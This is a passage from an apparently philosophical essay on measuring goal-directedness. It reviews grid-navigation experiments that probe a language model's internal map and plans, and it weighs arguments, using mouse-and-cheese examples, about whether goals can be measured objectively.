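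The grids with keys were more revealing. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the grids with locked doors could easily have thought that reaching the goal square was the model's only goal.

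Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. A probe identified the contents of each cell with about 70% accuracy. Its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. They treated this reconstruction as the model's own map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, so these may be sensible moves based on a slightly inaccurate picture of where things were.

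This evidence is suggestive but not strong. There are only four directions, and often more than one is optimal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit the map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the reconstructed map slightly less well than they fitted the real grid, on which it was right about 87% of the time. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the fit became better than for the real grid, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

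Another probe tested whether the model's plan could be read from its activity. Just before the model began to reason in writing, the probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time, and after the reasoning it did so 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all five of the model's next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity carried some information about its moves several steps ahead.

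A realist would also want to know whether this information causes the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. They accept that they have not established a causal link, so the probes may be detecting information that the model doesn't use in that form.

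### Does dependence on a model make goals subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their cases are variations on the mouse and the cheese.

If one mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none and another wanders at random, both get the same score, because every policy does equally well there. As with the salmon, no score from this grid can reveal the goal. An experimenter can still tell the mice apart by adding cheese, since only the first would head for it.

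In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the outcome is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, its choices make no difference and it scores 0. If the outcome includes which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse has a goal depends on how we choose to describe the situation.

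They put most weight on *granularity*, how finely one specifies a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Would it settle for the protein alone? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later? Each question divides one candidate goal into two, and there is no obvious place to stop. This is a harder version of Scheffler's problem of multiple goals, since no single experiment can separate all the candidates. But experiments can separate many of them one at a time, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece. If the mouse treats the old and new pieces alike in every test, the natural conclusion is that its goal doesn't specify a particular piece, and this vagueness doesn't make the goal a matter of opinion.

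Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that systems don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. These failures are weak evidence for such a general claim, and testing each network on examples of both tasks would presumably have shown which one it had learned.

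Their objection about computation is stronger in practice. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what anyone can measure, but as they say, the lack of a measurement is not evidence that there is nothing to measure.

They conclude that a score describes only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This seems correct, but a relation can be objective. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and everyone can agree on both speeds. Similarly, once we fix the options, the outcome variable and the circumstances, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning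 program that contains two agents with different goals in a detailed model and a single agent in a coarser one, and they regard both models as accurate.

Some frameworks are also better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's interests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may keep predicting a system's behaviour when its circumstances change, whereas spurious ones happen to fit one set of circumstances. When there is a locked door, GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour fits both "it wants the goal square" and "it wants keys and the goal square", but only the second description predicts what it does when the door is gone.

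The observer matters more in *Agents and Devices*, where the prior can reflect what the observer knows and how much they can compute. An engineer who has a torpedo's circuit diagram may predict it more easily as a device, while a sailor on the target ship does better to treat it as an agent. Although different descriptions are convenient for them, they can still agree on which way the torpedo would turn if the ship changed course.
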